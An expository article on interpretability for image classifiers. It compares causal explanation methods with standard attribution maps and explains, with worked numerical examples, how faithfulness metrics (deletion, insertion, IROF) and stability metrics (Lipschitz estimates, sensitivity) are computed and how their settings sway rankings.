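# Causal explanations of image classifiers compared with standard attribution methods: faithfulness and stability

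## Attribution maps, interventions and what makes an explanation causal

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes the pixel values of an image and returns a score for every class it has learned, such as "goldfish" or "tiger cat". The network has millions of numerical parameters, and a person can learn almost nothing from reading them about why an image received a particular label. Explanation methods try to identify the reasons, most often by producing an attribution map, also called a saliency map, which is an array of scores for how important each pixel or region is to the classifier's output. An engineer might use one to check whether a network recognises cows by the animal or by the grass around it.

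Attribution methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A smaller family of causal methods aims for a firmer basis by defining importance through the effects of interventions, which are deliberate changes to a part of the system, or through a formal definition of cause. Some papers on causal methods also dismiss the older methods as measures of correlation, as *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks* (Ahmad, Bereux and colleagues, 2023) does in its opening lines. Whether this is fair depends on what the older methods compute.

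### Classifiers, image sets and networks

A classifier's last layer produces one real number per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one, using p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k), where z_c is the logit for class c. A class's probability can therefore fall while its own logit stays the same, because another class's logit rose. Some explanation methods track the logit, some track the probability, and some track only whether the top class stays the same.

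Most of the published comparisons use these image sets:

- MNIST: 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits.
- CIFAR-10: 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes.
- ImageNet: more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.
- CUB: about 11,800 photographs of 200 bird species.
- VOC2012: everyday photographs with labelled objects from 20 classes.
- ECSSD: 1,000 photographs, each with an outline of its most conspicuous object.

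The networks are mostly convolutional. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image, and each filter's responses form a grid called a feature map. VGG is a plain stack of such layers. ResNet adds shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it. ConvNeXt is a later convolutional design that borrows from the vision transformer, which splits the image into patches and uses a mechanism called attention to relate them.

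### How the standard methods make a map

A plain gradient map shows the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, so a high value means that a slight change to the pixel would change the score a lot. The map can assign zero to a pixel that contributed to the score, because the gradient is zero wherever the function is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays level, so at x = 2 the gradient is zero although x produced the whole output.

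**Integrated Gradients.** Sundararajan and colleagues repair this by starting from a reference image x′, usually black, and collecting gradients along the straight line from there to the real image x:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice 20 to 300 gradient computations approximate the integral.

**GradientShap** approximates Shapley values from game theory. An input's Shapley value is its average contribution to the output over all the orders in which the inputs could be added. GradientShap draws many reference images from a distribution. For each one, it takes the gradient at a random point between the reference and the real image, then multiplies it by the difference between the two images. It then averages the results.

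*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. It averages the gradient of the class logit over each map to get one weight per map, sums the weighted maps, and keeps only the positive values. The result is coarse (14 by 14 cells for VGG), and software enlarges it to the size of the image.

**Occlusion.** A patch of uniform colour slides over the image. The map records how far the class score falls at each position.

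**LIME** first uses a segmentation algorithm to divide the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It then hides random selections of superpixels, runs the classifier on each altered image, and fits a linear regression whose coefficients become the scores. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) describes the fill value, which replaces the hidden pixels, as an average of neighbouring pixels.

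*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) multiplies the image by thousands of random masks. A pixel's importance is the average class score over the masks that leave it visible, S(λ) = E[f(I ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 1]. RISE makes each mask by enlarging a small random grid and shifting it at random, because switching single pixels on and off independently can cause misleading changes in the classifier's score.

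### Observing and intervening

The vocabulary of causal explanation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A structural causal model consists of variables and, for each of them, a function that computes its value from its direct causes; some variables get their values from outside the model. An intervention, written do(X = x), deletes the function for X, puts the constant x in its place and leaves all the other functions alone. The usual measure of what follows is the average treatment effect,

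ATE = E[y | do(z1)] − E[y | do(z0)],

which is the mean output under one setting minus the mean output under another. In the work of Ahmad and colleagues, z1 removes a connection inside the network, z0 leaves it in place, and the mean runs over images of one class.

Setting a variable differs from observing it. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show this with a function that ignores its second input, f(x1, x2) = x1. In their data the two inputs are always equal, and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. Observing x2 = 1 implies that x1 = 1, so the expected output rises from 1/2 to 1. Setting x2 to 1 doesn't change the distribution of x1, so the expected output stays at 1/2. When both inputs are 1, Shapley values computed from observation credit x2 with 1/4, while those computed from intervention correctly credit it with 0. Photographs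 contain many correlated inputs like these, because neighbouring pixels nearly always resemble each other.

Neural networks are unusually convenient for causal analysis. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, point out that a feedforward network is already a structural causal model, because each neuron is a known function of the previous layer. Someone studying a classifier therefore has the full causal structure and can try any intervention by running the network again, whereas an epidemiologist has to infer the structure from incomplete data and often cannot run the experiment. It is still hard to choose which interventions to try, because even a small image allows more combinations of hidden pixels than anyone could test.

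### Where an intervention can go

The most obvious place to intervene is the input. In *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026) assign every pixel a binary variable, with 1 for its original value and 0 for a fill value, and record whether the classifier still returns the original class. They treat these variables as causally independent. Pixels in a photograph correlate strongly, but covering one does not change the others, so the assumption is reasonable for images. However, an image with large blacked-out areas is out of distribution, unlike anything in the training data, and the classifier's score may fall for that reason alone. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a general dilemma in which interventional methods run into this problem and conditional methods need an extra model of how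 the features depend on one another.

A second approach changes the network instead of the image. Ahmad and colleagues multiply the outgoing weights of a neuron or filter by a factor, zero in the simplest case, and test whether the class's logit changes by more than chance would explain. They call a neuron necessary if cutting its connections significantly lowers the output. The image stays natural, but later layers may receive combinations of signals that never arose in training.

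The third place to intervene is the scene in the picture. In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) intervene on properties such as glasses or hair colour in photographs of faces. A change does spread here, because a causal model of those properties determines what else should change. Making a person old, for example, also makes grey hair more likely. An image generator then produces the altered face for the classifier. The resulting explanation is in terms people use, but its quality depends on the causal model and the generator.

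An attribution map may not reflect how much a change to the image affects the model's behavior. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) studied game-playing agents and found that different changes to the displayed score hurt their play by different amounts, while the saliency maps stayed similar.

### Are the standard methods only correlational?

Occlusion is an intervention on the input by any textbook definition, because the experimenter covers a patch, holds the rest of the image fixed and measures the change in the output. Ahmad and colleagues therefore cannot be right about occlusion when they extend their criticism to perturbation methods, which they say "focus on correlations between local perturbations of raw inputs and model output". RISE and LIME cover many patches at once and choose them at random, so no hidden common cause can connect the mask with the score. LIME's regression therefore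 estimates the effects of masking, just as a regression on a randomised trial estimates the effects of treatment. Chattopadhyay and colleagues object that this regression captures correlation and not causation, which is a sound warning about passively collected data, but LIME creates its own data by randomised masking. Its real limitation is that a linear model may fit the classifier poorly.

RISE has a smaller problem. Its masks start as coarse grids, so a pixel and its neighbours are nearly always shown or hidden together, and each pixel's score partly reflects theirs. This blurs the map, but the experiment is still interventional.

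Perturbation methods in general have also been described in causal terms. *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test* (2024) writes the ordinary perturbation test as a structural causal model and states that most existing tests fit it. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) describe 26 methods by how each removes features, which model behaviour it measures, and how it summarises the effects. They regard all 26 as applications of subtractive counterfactual reasoning, in which one judges a factor by imagining the outcome without it. The 26 include occlusion and CXPlain, which its developers present as causal. Both methods remove features one at a time by replacing them with zeros. Occlusion measures the change in the prediction, while CXPlain measures the change in the prediction's error. This difference is a weak basis for calling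 one of them causal and the other correlational.

A gradient is the effect, per unit of change, of a very small intervention on an input. Chattopadhyay and colleagues, who believed their attribution method was the first for neural networks to be built from causal principles, still class both gradient and perturbation methods as special cases of the individual causal effect. This effect is the output for one image with input i set to some value, minus the output for the same image unchanged. If the new value is the old one plus ε, then dividing the effect by ε and letting ε shrink to zero gives the partial derivative.

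Their remaining objection is that the gradient is a misleading measure of importance. For f = x1 × x2 at the point (5, 1000), the derivative is 1000 for x1 and 5 for x2, yet in their view x2 contributed more. This example gives the objection only limited support, because setting either input to zero lowers the output by 5000, so a removal test ranks the inputs equally. The derivative correctly describes the effect of a small change in an input, but it is misleading when read as the effect of removing that input.

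In the most recent survey, Sarpong and Commey take the opposite view. They hold that most attribution methods, including every gradient-based one, compute "associational quantities" and become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose. Part of this disagreement is about what counts as the cause. Janzing and colleagues distinguish an object's true features from the algorithm's numerical inputs. The inputs cause the output, and working out the effect of changing them requires no further causal knowledge. A claim that a person's actual grey hair affects the classifier's output does need assumptions about the world, and Sarpong and Commey are right about claims of that kind. They overstate their case on the narrower question of what the classifier does with its input, and they themselves describe replacing absent features with reference values as a "hard intervention" in their notation.

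The correlational label still fits SHAP values as Lundberg and Lee define them. Their definition uses conditional expectation, which is observational and can credit an input that the model ignores. To simplify computation, they approximate it by treating the features as independent. Janzing and colleagues argue that this approximation is the right quantity to compute in the first place. Grad-CAM is hard to classify for a different reason. Its gradients measure the effects of small changes to feature maps, but after averaging, weighting and clipping, the value at a given location no longer measures the effect of a change there.

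Almost every method in these comparisons involves an intervention. The methods differ in where they make the change, how large it is (from infinitesimal to hiding half the image), and how they combine the results. For example, Chattopadhyay and colleagues compute an average causal effect by setting one input and averaging over the values of all the others, so the result describes the network in general, whereas occlusion holds the other pixels at their values in one particular photograph.

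Causal methods also differ from standard attribution methods in basing their results on a definition of cause, which is the strongest argument for treating them as distinct. Chockler and colleagues say that no earlier tool for image classifiers was based on formal definitions of cause and explanation. Their tool returns the smallest set of pixels its search can find that is sufficient for the class, and anyone can check that the set is sufficient by running the classifier on those pixels alone. RISE also has an exact formula, but it defines an average score for each pixel, with no threshold for deciding which pixels caused the prediction.

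### Two regions that can stand in for each other

A small example shows how much the choice of intervention matters. Suppose a photograph contains one goldfish in region A, another in region B and a plant in region C. The classifier's goldfish score is max(A, B), where A and B are each 1 when visible and 0 when hidden. All three regions are visible, so the score is 1.

Single deletion, as in occlusion with one patch per region, hides one region at a time. When A is hidden, the score stays at 1 because B is still visible, and vice versa. Hiding C doesn't change the score either. All three regions therefore get zero, and the map doesn't distinguish a goldfish from a plant.

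Joint deletion does better, because hiding A and B together lowers the score to 0, while hiding A and C, or B and C, leaves it at 1. A part is necessary if removing it loses the prediction, so the two fish are necessary together but not individually. A test that removes regions cumulatively will show no drop until both fish are gone.

The test for sufficiency reverses the procedure by hiding everything and then restoring a part. A part is sufficient if keeping it alone preserves the prediction. A alone scores 1, B alone scores 1 and C alone scores 0, so there are two minimal explanations, each a single fish. Explanations must be minimal because A and C together also score 1, so the plant could otherwise be included.

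Averages over many masks fall in between. The table gives the results when each region is visible half the time, independently of the others.

| Quantity | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in score when this region alone is hidden | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score when this region alone is visible | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| RISE: mean score when the region is visible | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| LIME's regression, all masks weighted equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
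| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

RISE gives the plant 0.75 because at least one fish is visible in three quarters of the masks, whether or not the plant is, but it still ranks the regions correctly. LIME and the Shapley value give each fish 0.5 and the plant 0. From these scores, a reader cannot tell whether the classifier needs both fish, needs only one, or adds half a point for each.

If the second fish is slightly fainter, so that A = 1 and B = 0.9, the methods disagree again. B alone would still score 0.9, but the gradient is 1 for A and 0 for B. Integrated Gradients from a black reference also assigns the whole score to A, because A stays larger than B along the whole path. The Shapley values are 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B.

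Lundberg and Lee asked 52 people to divide a sum that three men had earned together. The sum equalled the highest of the men's individual scores, which were 5, 4 and 0. The Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0, and the participants' divisions were much closer to these than to the values from competing methods. This is evidence about how people share credit, but fairness has no bearing on how a classifier works. Sundararajan and colleagues had already considered a similar problem using the minimum, min(x1, x2), instead of the maximum. For inputs of 1 and 3, their method gives all the credit to x1, while the Shapley approach splits it equally. They commented that "it seems somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other".

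## How faithfulness is measured

An attribution map is faithful if its scores reflect what the classifier's output depends on. The correct score for each pixel is unknown, so researchers test a map indirectly. They alter parts of the image in the order the map ranks them, run the classifier on each altered version and reduce the results to one number. Published comparisons use a handful of such measures, each with settings that the experimenter has to choose.

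### Deletion and insertion

The usual form of these tests comes from Petsiuk and colleagues, who published them with RISE and called them causal metrics. The deletion test replaces pixels with a fill value, a few at a time from the highest score to the lowest, and records the probability of the predicted class after each step until none of the original pixels remain. The deletion AUC is the area under the curve of this probability against the fraction of pixels removed. It is low when the probability drops sharply early on, as it should if the map ranks the pixels that matter first. The insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a good map makes the probability rise early and gives a high insertion AUC.

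Suppose an image consists of four equal regions. The classifier gives the full image a score of 0.8 and a blank image 0.1. The regions add 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 to the score, regardless of which other regions are visible. The table shows how the score changes as the program removes or restores one region at a time.

| Test and order | Start | 1 region | 2 regions | 3 regions | 4 regions | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
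| Deletion, most important first | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2875 |
| Deletion, least important first | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6125 |
| Insertion, most important first | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6125 |
| Insertion, least important first | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2875 |

The areas come from the trapezoidal rule, which counts the first and last values at half weight. For the first row, the area is ¼ × (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05) = 0.2875.

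The value 0.6125 appears twice because inserting the most important pixels first produces the same images, in reverse order, as deleting the least important first. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) point this out in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*. The equivalence holds as long as both tests use the same fill value.

Chockler and colleagues divide each curve by the classifier's confidence in the full image so that images with different initial confidences can be compared. In the example, this gives a deletion AUC of 0.359 and an insertion AUC of 0.766. A normalised insertion AUC can validly exceed 1. For example, a photograph's insertion curve might run 0.1, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.4 because the last region contains a second object that raises the probability of another class. The raw area is then 0.5625, and dividing by the final 0.4 gives 1.41. ReX, the tool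 that Chockler and colleagues built, averages 1.22 on VOC2012 with a ResNet50. The division also changes how much each image counts, since the same raw area counts twice as much at an initial confidence of 0.4 as at 0.8.

### IROF

Removing a single pixel tells a classifier little, because its neighbours carry nearly the same information. Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *IROF*, therefore remove whole segments, about 300 superpixels like those LIME uses. Each segment receives the average of the map's scores inside it. The program then replaces the segments with the mean colour of the whole dataset, highest average first, and records the class score after each step. The formula is

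IROF = (1/N) Σ_n AOC( F(X_n^l)_y / F(X_n^0)_y ), for l = 0, …, L,

where X_n^l is image n without its l top-ranked segments, F(·)_y is the score for class y, and AOC is the area over the curve, that is, one minus the area under it. High values are better. In the four-region example, the normalised curve is 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125, with an area of 0.359 under it, so IROF is about 0.641.

If both metrics use the same regions and fill value, IROF equals one minus the normalised deletion AUC, so a method that scores best on both has passed much the same test twice. The two metrics can still differ in practice, because deletion usually works pixel by pixel. Gevaert and colleagues note that a method might do well on deletion by finding the few pixels that disturb the network most, without finding the most important regions.

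Papers also calculate IROF in different ways. Gevaert and colleagues use about 100 segments, skip the normalisation and report the area under the curve, so lower is better. Ahmad and colleagues keep the normalisation but replace the pixels of a region with "their corresponding mean value", which seems to mean the region's own mean colour. If so, the image at the end of their test would be a mosaic of flat-coloured regions instead of a uniform grey, and the classifier might still recognise something in it. IROF scores from different papers are comparable only if these details match.

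### Sufficient sets, single deletions and the size of the scores

Chockler and colleagues also extract a sufficient set of pixels from each map and measure its area. Their program starts with everything masked, adds pixels from the top of the ranking, and stops as soon as the classifier returns the original class. The result is the fraction of the image shown at that point, and smaller is better. Suppose that in the four-region example the classifier returns the original class whenever its probability exceeds 0.45. The correct order then needs one region, an area of 0.25, while the reverse order needs all four. The procedure is greedy and never removes a pixel it has added, so the set is sufficient but not necessarily the smallest.

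This measure depends only on which class ranks first, not on the classifier's confidence. Gevaert and colleagues propose a similar count of inserted pixels and a matching count of how many pixels must be deleted before the class changes. They argue that a curve for one class can fail to show when another class overtakes it.

Deletion and insertion use only the order of the pixels. A map that gives the four regions scores of 100, 3, 2 and 1 has the same AUCs as one that gives their true contributions of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. To test the scores themselves, one can delete each region on its own and correlate the drop in output with the region's score. The correlation is 1 for the true contributions and 0.89 for the exaggerated scores. This test is the simplest case of Sensitivity-n, which removes random sets of n pixels and correlates each set's total score with the resulting drop.

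These correlations can be tiny on photographs. In *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, Murphy and Shrestha (2026) tested eight methods on 1,000 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50. The best method reached a correlation of 0.08, and Integrated Gradients reached 0.02. Sampling is part of the problem. Gevaert and colleagues draw 100 random sets of pixels per image, a very small fraction of the possible sets, and suggest removing segments instead of pixels to get a clearer signal.

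Average drop also depends on the size of the scores. It rescales the map to run from 0 to 1, multiplies the image by it, and measures the average percentage by which the class score falls. Low values are better, because they mean that the highlighted parts were enough to preserve most of the class score. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) reports average drop for MDA, a method that searches, image by image, for the ordering of patches that does best on deletion and insertion. On a vision transformer, MDA beats Integrated Gradients on both, with a deletion AUC of 0.156 against 0.186 and an insertion AUC of 0.611 against 0.554. But its average drop is worse, at 48.7% against 22.9%, which suggests that doing well on the metrics a method optimises is weak evidence that it would do well on others.

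### Agreement with people

Localisation scores instead measure how well an explanation matches the area where a person marked the object. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest point lies inside a box that a person drew around the object, and the final score is the share of hits. Other localisation scores measure how much of the explanation falls inside a human-drawn outline.

These scores measure agreement with people. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises a car partly by the road under it. A map that correctly highlights the road would score lower than one that wrongly highlights only the car. They still report pointing game accuracy, but warn that high accuracy may not reflect the causes of the network's decision. On VOC photographs with a ResNet50, RISE scored 88.9% and CAM, an older method, scored 90.6%.

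Murphy and Shrestha's results show how far localisation scores can diverge from insertion and deletion scores. On the ResNet-50, 49% of the positive attribution from plain gradients fell inside the object's outline, close to the 52% for Integrated Gradients. But when they ranked pixels by positive attribution, the insertion AUC exceeded the deletion AUC by only 0.004 for plain gradients, compared with 0.076 for Integrated Gradients. Localisation scores also depend on object size, since a uniform map would score 40% if the object filled 40% of the picture.

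Localisation is more informative about the model when the experimenter knows what caused the prediction. Gevaert and colleagues add an adversarial patch, a small pattern designed to change the classifier's answer, to an image and measure how well the highest-scoring pixels overlap with it. Because the patch caused the new answer, a faithful map should highlight at least part of it.

### Settings that change the result

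Petsiuk and colleagues considered several ways to remove a pixel and found drawbacks in each. When they restored pixels onto a plain background, the shape of the restored area could mislead the classifier. An oval patch, for example, might be classified as a balloon. They chose a blurred background for insertion because it has fewer sharp edges, and noted that it raised the scores of all methods. For deletion they chose a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred spot from its surroundings.

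Suppose the example used a blurred image that still scores 0.3 instead of the blank one, and each region's contribution shrank in proportion. With the regions in the same correct order, the insertion AUC would rise from 0.6125 to 0.666 and the deletion AUC from 0.2875 to 0.434. Insertion would look better and deletion worse, although the map is the same.

The choice of fill value can also reverse a ranking. Schinagl and colleagues scored maps for a vision transformer on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with black, mean-colour and blurred fills. Their own method, AHA, is a network trained to produce maps that score well on deletion and insertion. On insertion, MDA led AHA by 0.577 to 0.569 with black and by 0.601 to 0.599 with the mean colour, but AHA led by 0.666 to 0.656 with blur. Switching from black to blur raised both scores by roughly ten times the gap between them. Larger differences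 held under all three fills, with a version of AHA that adjusts itself to each image ranked first and Grad-CAM last.

They also repeated the comparison under the protocol of MDA's developers, which uses 5,000 images that the classifier is confident about and, for insertion, a blur adapted to each image. Under the standard protocol, MDA had done worse on insertion than TIS, a method that removes subsets of patches (0.611 against 0.638, averaged over the three fills). Under the developers' protocol, MDA did better than TIS (0.856 against 0.761).

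Rieger and Hansen found a similar sensitivity to fill colour when they tested whether IROF scores a plain gradient map differently from random guessing. They removed the top tenth of the segments in forty images. The difference was statistically significant when they filled the removed segments with the mean colour (p = 0.000004) but not when they used black (p = 0.12), although the table's caption gives every p-value as below 0.05.

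In the example, removing two regions at a time instead of one leaves three points on the curve and raises the deletion AUC for the correct order from 0.2875 to 0.325. Larger steps can also make ordering mistakes undetectable. A map that swaps the two most important regions would score 0.3375 with single steps, but with double steps it scores 0.325, the same as the correct map. When there are few steps, the AUC also depends noticeably on the formula. Schinagl and colleagues write it as a plain average that leaves out the starting point, which would give 0.2 for deletion and 0.7 for insertion in the example.

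Some experimenters stop before they have altered every pixel. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) mentions studies that score only the first 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels. Gevaert and colleagues stop deletion at 15% to keep the images from going too far out of distribution. A curve that stops at 15% doesn't test the order of the remaining 85% of pixels, as a full curve would.

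If the segmentation joins the two most important regions into one segment and the other two into another, the best possible IROF falls from 0.641 to 0.594. If it joins the most important region with the useless one, the best possible score is 0.469. The map is unchanged, but its scores now apply to segments that mix important and unimportant pixels. Rieger and Hansen chose 300 segments without testing that choice systematically. A second segmentation algorithm gave similar results in preliminary runs.

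Petsiuk and colleagues track the probability, while Gevaert and colleagues and Murphy and Shrestha track the logit. Suppose a two-class classifier gives an image logits of 10 and 2. Removing one region lowers the first logit to 7, and then removing another lowers it to 2, while the second logit stays at 2. On the logit scale, the first region accounts for three eighths of the total drop. On the probability scale, it accounts for only about 1%, because the probability goes from 0.9997 to 0.993 and then to 0.5. Probability curves for confident predictions therefore tend to stay flat and then fall sharply, and the AUC depends mostly on when they fall.

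Faithfulness rankings can depend on whether pixels are ranked by absolute or positive scores. Many methods give negative scores to pixels that count against the class. Ranking by absolute value means that deletion removes some of these pixels early, which can raise the class score. Murphy and Shrestha computed insertion AUC minus deletion AUC both ways. With absolute values, SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, scored 0.165 and Integrated Gradients scored 0.080. With positive scores only, their order reversed, as SmoothGrad fell to 0.020 and Integrated Gradients scored 0.076. Murphy and Shrestha's own method, Reveal-IG, scored slightly below the best method with absolute values (0.196 against 0.199) and well above the runner-up with positive scores only (0.234 against 0.104).

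The results above show that fill value and sign can change the ranking of methods on ImageNet. The arithmetic shows that step size, segment size and the choice between logit and probability must change the scores, but this doesn't establish how often they change the ranking.

### Random order as a control

A deletion AUC means little without the AUC of a random order for comparison, which shows how much of the result comes from damage to the image alone. In the four-region example, 0.2875 is a good result because the average over all possible orders is 0.45 and the worst order gets 0.6125. If hiding any one region dropped the classifier's score to 0.1, every map would get a deletion AUC of 0.1875, which looks better than 0.2875 but could not distinguish a good map from a bad one.

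A map with no information can still get a large part of a faithfulness score. Rieger and Hansen measured IROF, on a scale of 0 to 100, for five networks trained on ImageNet. Random order scored between 50.1 and 68.4, depending on the network, which is most of what Grad-CAM scored (73.5 to 86.1). They added a harder control, an edge detector that doesn't use the network. It scored 79.6 on VGG19, where Integrated Gradients scored 79.8, and it beat LIME on three of the five networks. On a network for diagnosing skin diseases, the edge detector scored 30.3 and beat both Integrated Gradients (29.2) and plain gradients (25.7). If an explanation method cannot clearly beat an edge detector, its score is little evidence that it explains the network.

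Some published scores fall below random. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) reports insertion scores on 2,000 ImageNet images for four networks. On the first network, random order scored 0.233, occlusion 0.154 and RISE 0.546. Occlusion scored below random order on three of the four. Petsiuk and colleagues had reported 0.662 for occlusion on a ResNet50, not far behind RISE's 0.727. Differences in settings probably explain much of this contrast, but their table has no random-order row, so readers cannot tell how occlusion's 0.662 compares with random order.

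### Why deletion and insertion can disagree

In the four-region example, the regions' contributions are additive, so the deletion and insertion AUCs sum to 0.9 for any order. The order that is best for one test is therefore always best for the other. The tests can disagree only when regions interact, like the two goldfish that can stand in for each other.

In an example with two fish, A and B, and a plant, C, the classifier's score is 1 if either fish is visible, and the plant has no effect. One map ranks them A, B, C, while another ranks the plant above the second fish, giving A, C, B. Insertion gives both maps 0.833 because the score reaches 1 as soon as A appears and stays there. Deletion gives the first map 0.5 and the second 0.833 because the score falls only when both fish are hidden. If the classifier instead needs both fish, deletion gives both maps 0.167 because hiding A is enough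 to lose the class, while insertion gives the first map 0.5 and the second 0.167.

Deletion tests whether parts of an image are necessary for the classification, and insertion tests whether they are sufficient. If an image shows two fish and either is enough for the classification, a method that looks for one small sufficient set can do very well on insertion without finding the second fish. No single deletion has any effect in this case, so the correlation between attribution scores and the effects of single deletions is undefined.

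In published results, different methods also do best on insertion and deletion. With a ResNet50, Chockler and colleagues found that ReX, which searches for sufficient sets, had the highest insertion AUC on all four of their image sets, while GradientShap had the lowest deletion AUC on all four. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) presents a method that scores patches by the statistical dependence between the output and whether they are hidden. This method scores best on deletion, while RISE scores best on insertion. The paper attributes the difference to the shape of the maps, because sharp maps improve deletion scores, while spread-out maps improve insertion scores by including secondary evidence from across the image. Changing the method's grid size moved its insertion and deletion scores in opposite directions.

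Researchers disagree about which test to trust more. *Making Sense of Dependence* and *Look at the Variance!* both prefer deletion, because its early steps stay close to the real image, whereas insertion starts from an artificial one. Chockler and colleagues prefer insertion and argue that a low deletion score is not a merit when an image contains several sufficient parts. Both arguments are reasonable, but each side prefers the test that suits its own method. The two papers that favour deletion present methods that lose to RISE on insertion, while Chockler and colleagues' method, ReX, wins on insertion and loses on deletion.

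## How stability is measured, and which standard methods are stable

Researchers test stability by altering an image very slightly and recording how much the attribution map changes, whereas faithfulness tests alter the image heavily and record the classifier's output. Standard methods often give different explanations for two photographs that look identical and that the classifier treats identically, although a user would expect much the same explanation for both. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, searched for a tiny change to a photograph of a bull mastiff that would alter a ResNet's plain gradient map as much as possible. The probability of the predicted class went from 0.7308 to 0.7307, and the two photographs were almost indistinguishable, but the maps looked very different.

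### What each measure divides by

The search maximised the local Lipschitz estimate, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola define as

L(x) = max ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ within a distance ε of x,

where Φ(x) is the map for image x and the double bars denote Euclidean length. The estimate divides the change in the map by the change in the input, and lower values mean more stability. It has no ideal value, so it is useful only for comparing methods.

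Nobody can try every nearby image, so the reported number is the largest ratio that a search finds, and more tries can only raise it. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allowed 200 evaluations for most methods but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slow. On 100 MNIST digits, LIME still ranked as the least stable, even though the smaller budget probably made it look more stable than it would have otherwise. Ahmad and colleagues, who also compare their causal method with others on this measure, used ten random runs of added noise per image.

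In *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (2019), Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues define maximum sensitivity as the largest change in the map, max ‖Φ(x′) − Φ(x)‖, over all x′ within a radius r of x. They don't divide by the distance between x and x′, as the Lipschitz ratio does, because that ratio can grow without limit in networks with ReLU units. In the earlier example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the gradient drops from 1 to 0 at x = 1. Moving x from 0.999 to 1.001 changes the gradient by 1, so the ratio is 500. A smaller step across x = 1 would make the ratio larger, while the maximum sensitivity would stay at 1.

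*Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) measures relative stability in two steps. It first divides the change in each score by the original score, because different methods produce scores of very different sizes. It then divides the length of the result by the relative change in the input, the relative change in the network's internal activations, or the absolute change in its logits. The last two options allow a map to change more when the network's behaviour changes more. The first step is a drawback for images because a score close to zero can change by thousands of percent without a noticeable difference in the map, and Grad-CAM sets many scores to exactly zero. Agarwal and colleagues tested the measures on tables of financial and criminal-justice records, where SmoothGrad was the most stable method.

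Simpson, Millar and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Lipschitzness and The Stable Rank for Comparing Explanation Models*, object that the local Lipschitz estimate has no upper bound and describes only one image at a time. They prefer astuteness, the probability that the attribution maps of two nearby inputs differ by at most λ times the distance between the inputs. Their normalised version avoids having to pick a single λ. Their proofs for Integrated Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad link astuteness to the network's smoothness, so part of a method's apparent stability comes from the classifier.

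### How to get a good score with a bad map

Suppose a map gives two pixels scores of 2 and 1, and moving the input by 0.1 changes them to 1.8 and 1.3. The map has moved by √(0.2² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.36, so the local Lipschitz estimate is about 3.6, provided no other nearby input gives a larger ratio. The table shows how processing the same map in different ways affects the estimate.

| Processing | Map before | Map after | Estimate |
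|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | (1.8, 1.3) | 3.6 |
| Halve every score | (1, 0.5) | (0.9, 0.65) | 1.8 |
| Divide each map by its largest score | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0.72) | 2.2 |
| Give both pixels their average | (1.5, 1.5) | (1.55, 1.55) | 0.7 |
| Replace the map with a constant | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 |

Halving every score makes the map look twice as stable, although the ranking of the pixels is the same. Comparing raw scores can therefore favor a method just because its scores are small. Dividing each map by its largest score solves this, because the result is 2.2 with or without the halving. Relative stability also solves it, because it uses proportional changes. The scores change by −10% and +30%, which gives a vector of length 0.32. If the input change takes one pixel from 0.5 to 0.6, a change of 20%, the relative input stability is 0.32 / 0.2 = 1.6 at either scale.

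Normalising doesn't help with the last two rows. Averaging the two pixels cuts the estimate by a factor of five, but the map no longer indicates which pixel matters more. The constant map gets a perfect 0 and contains no information.

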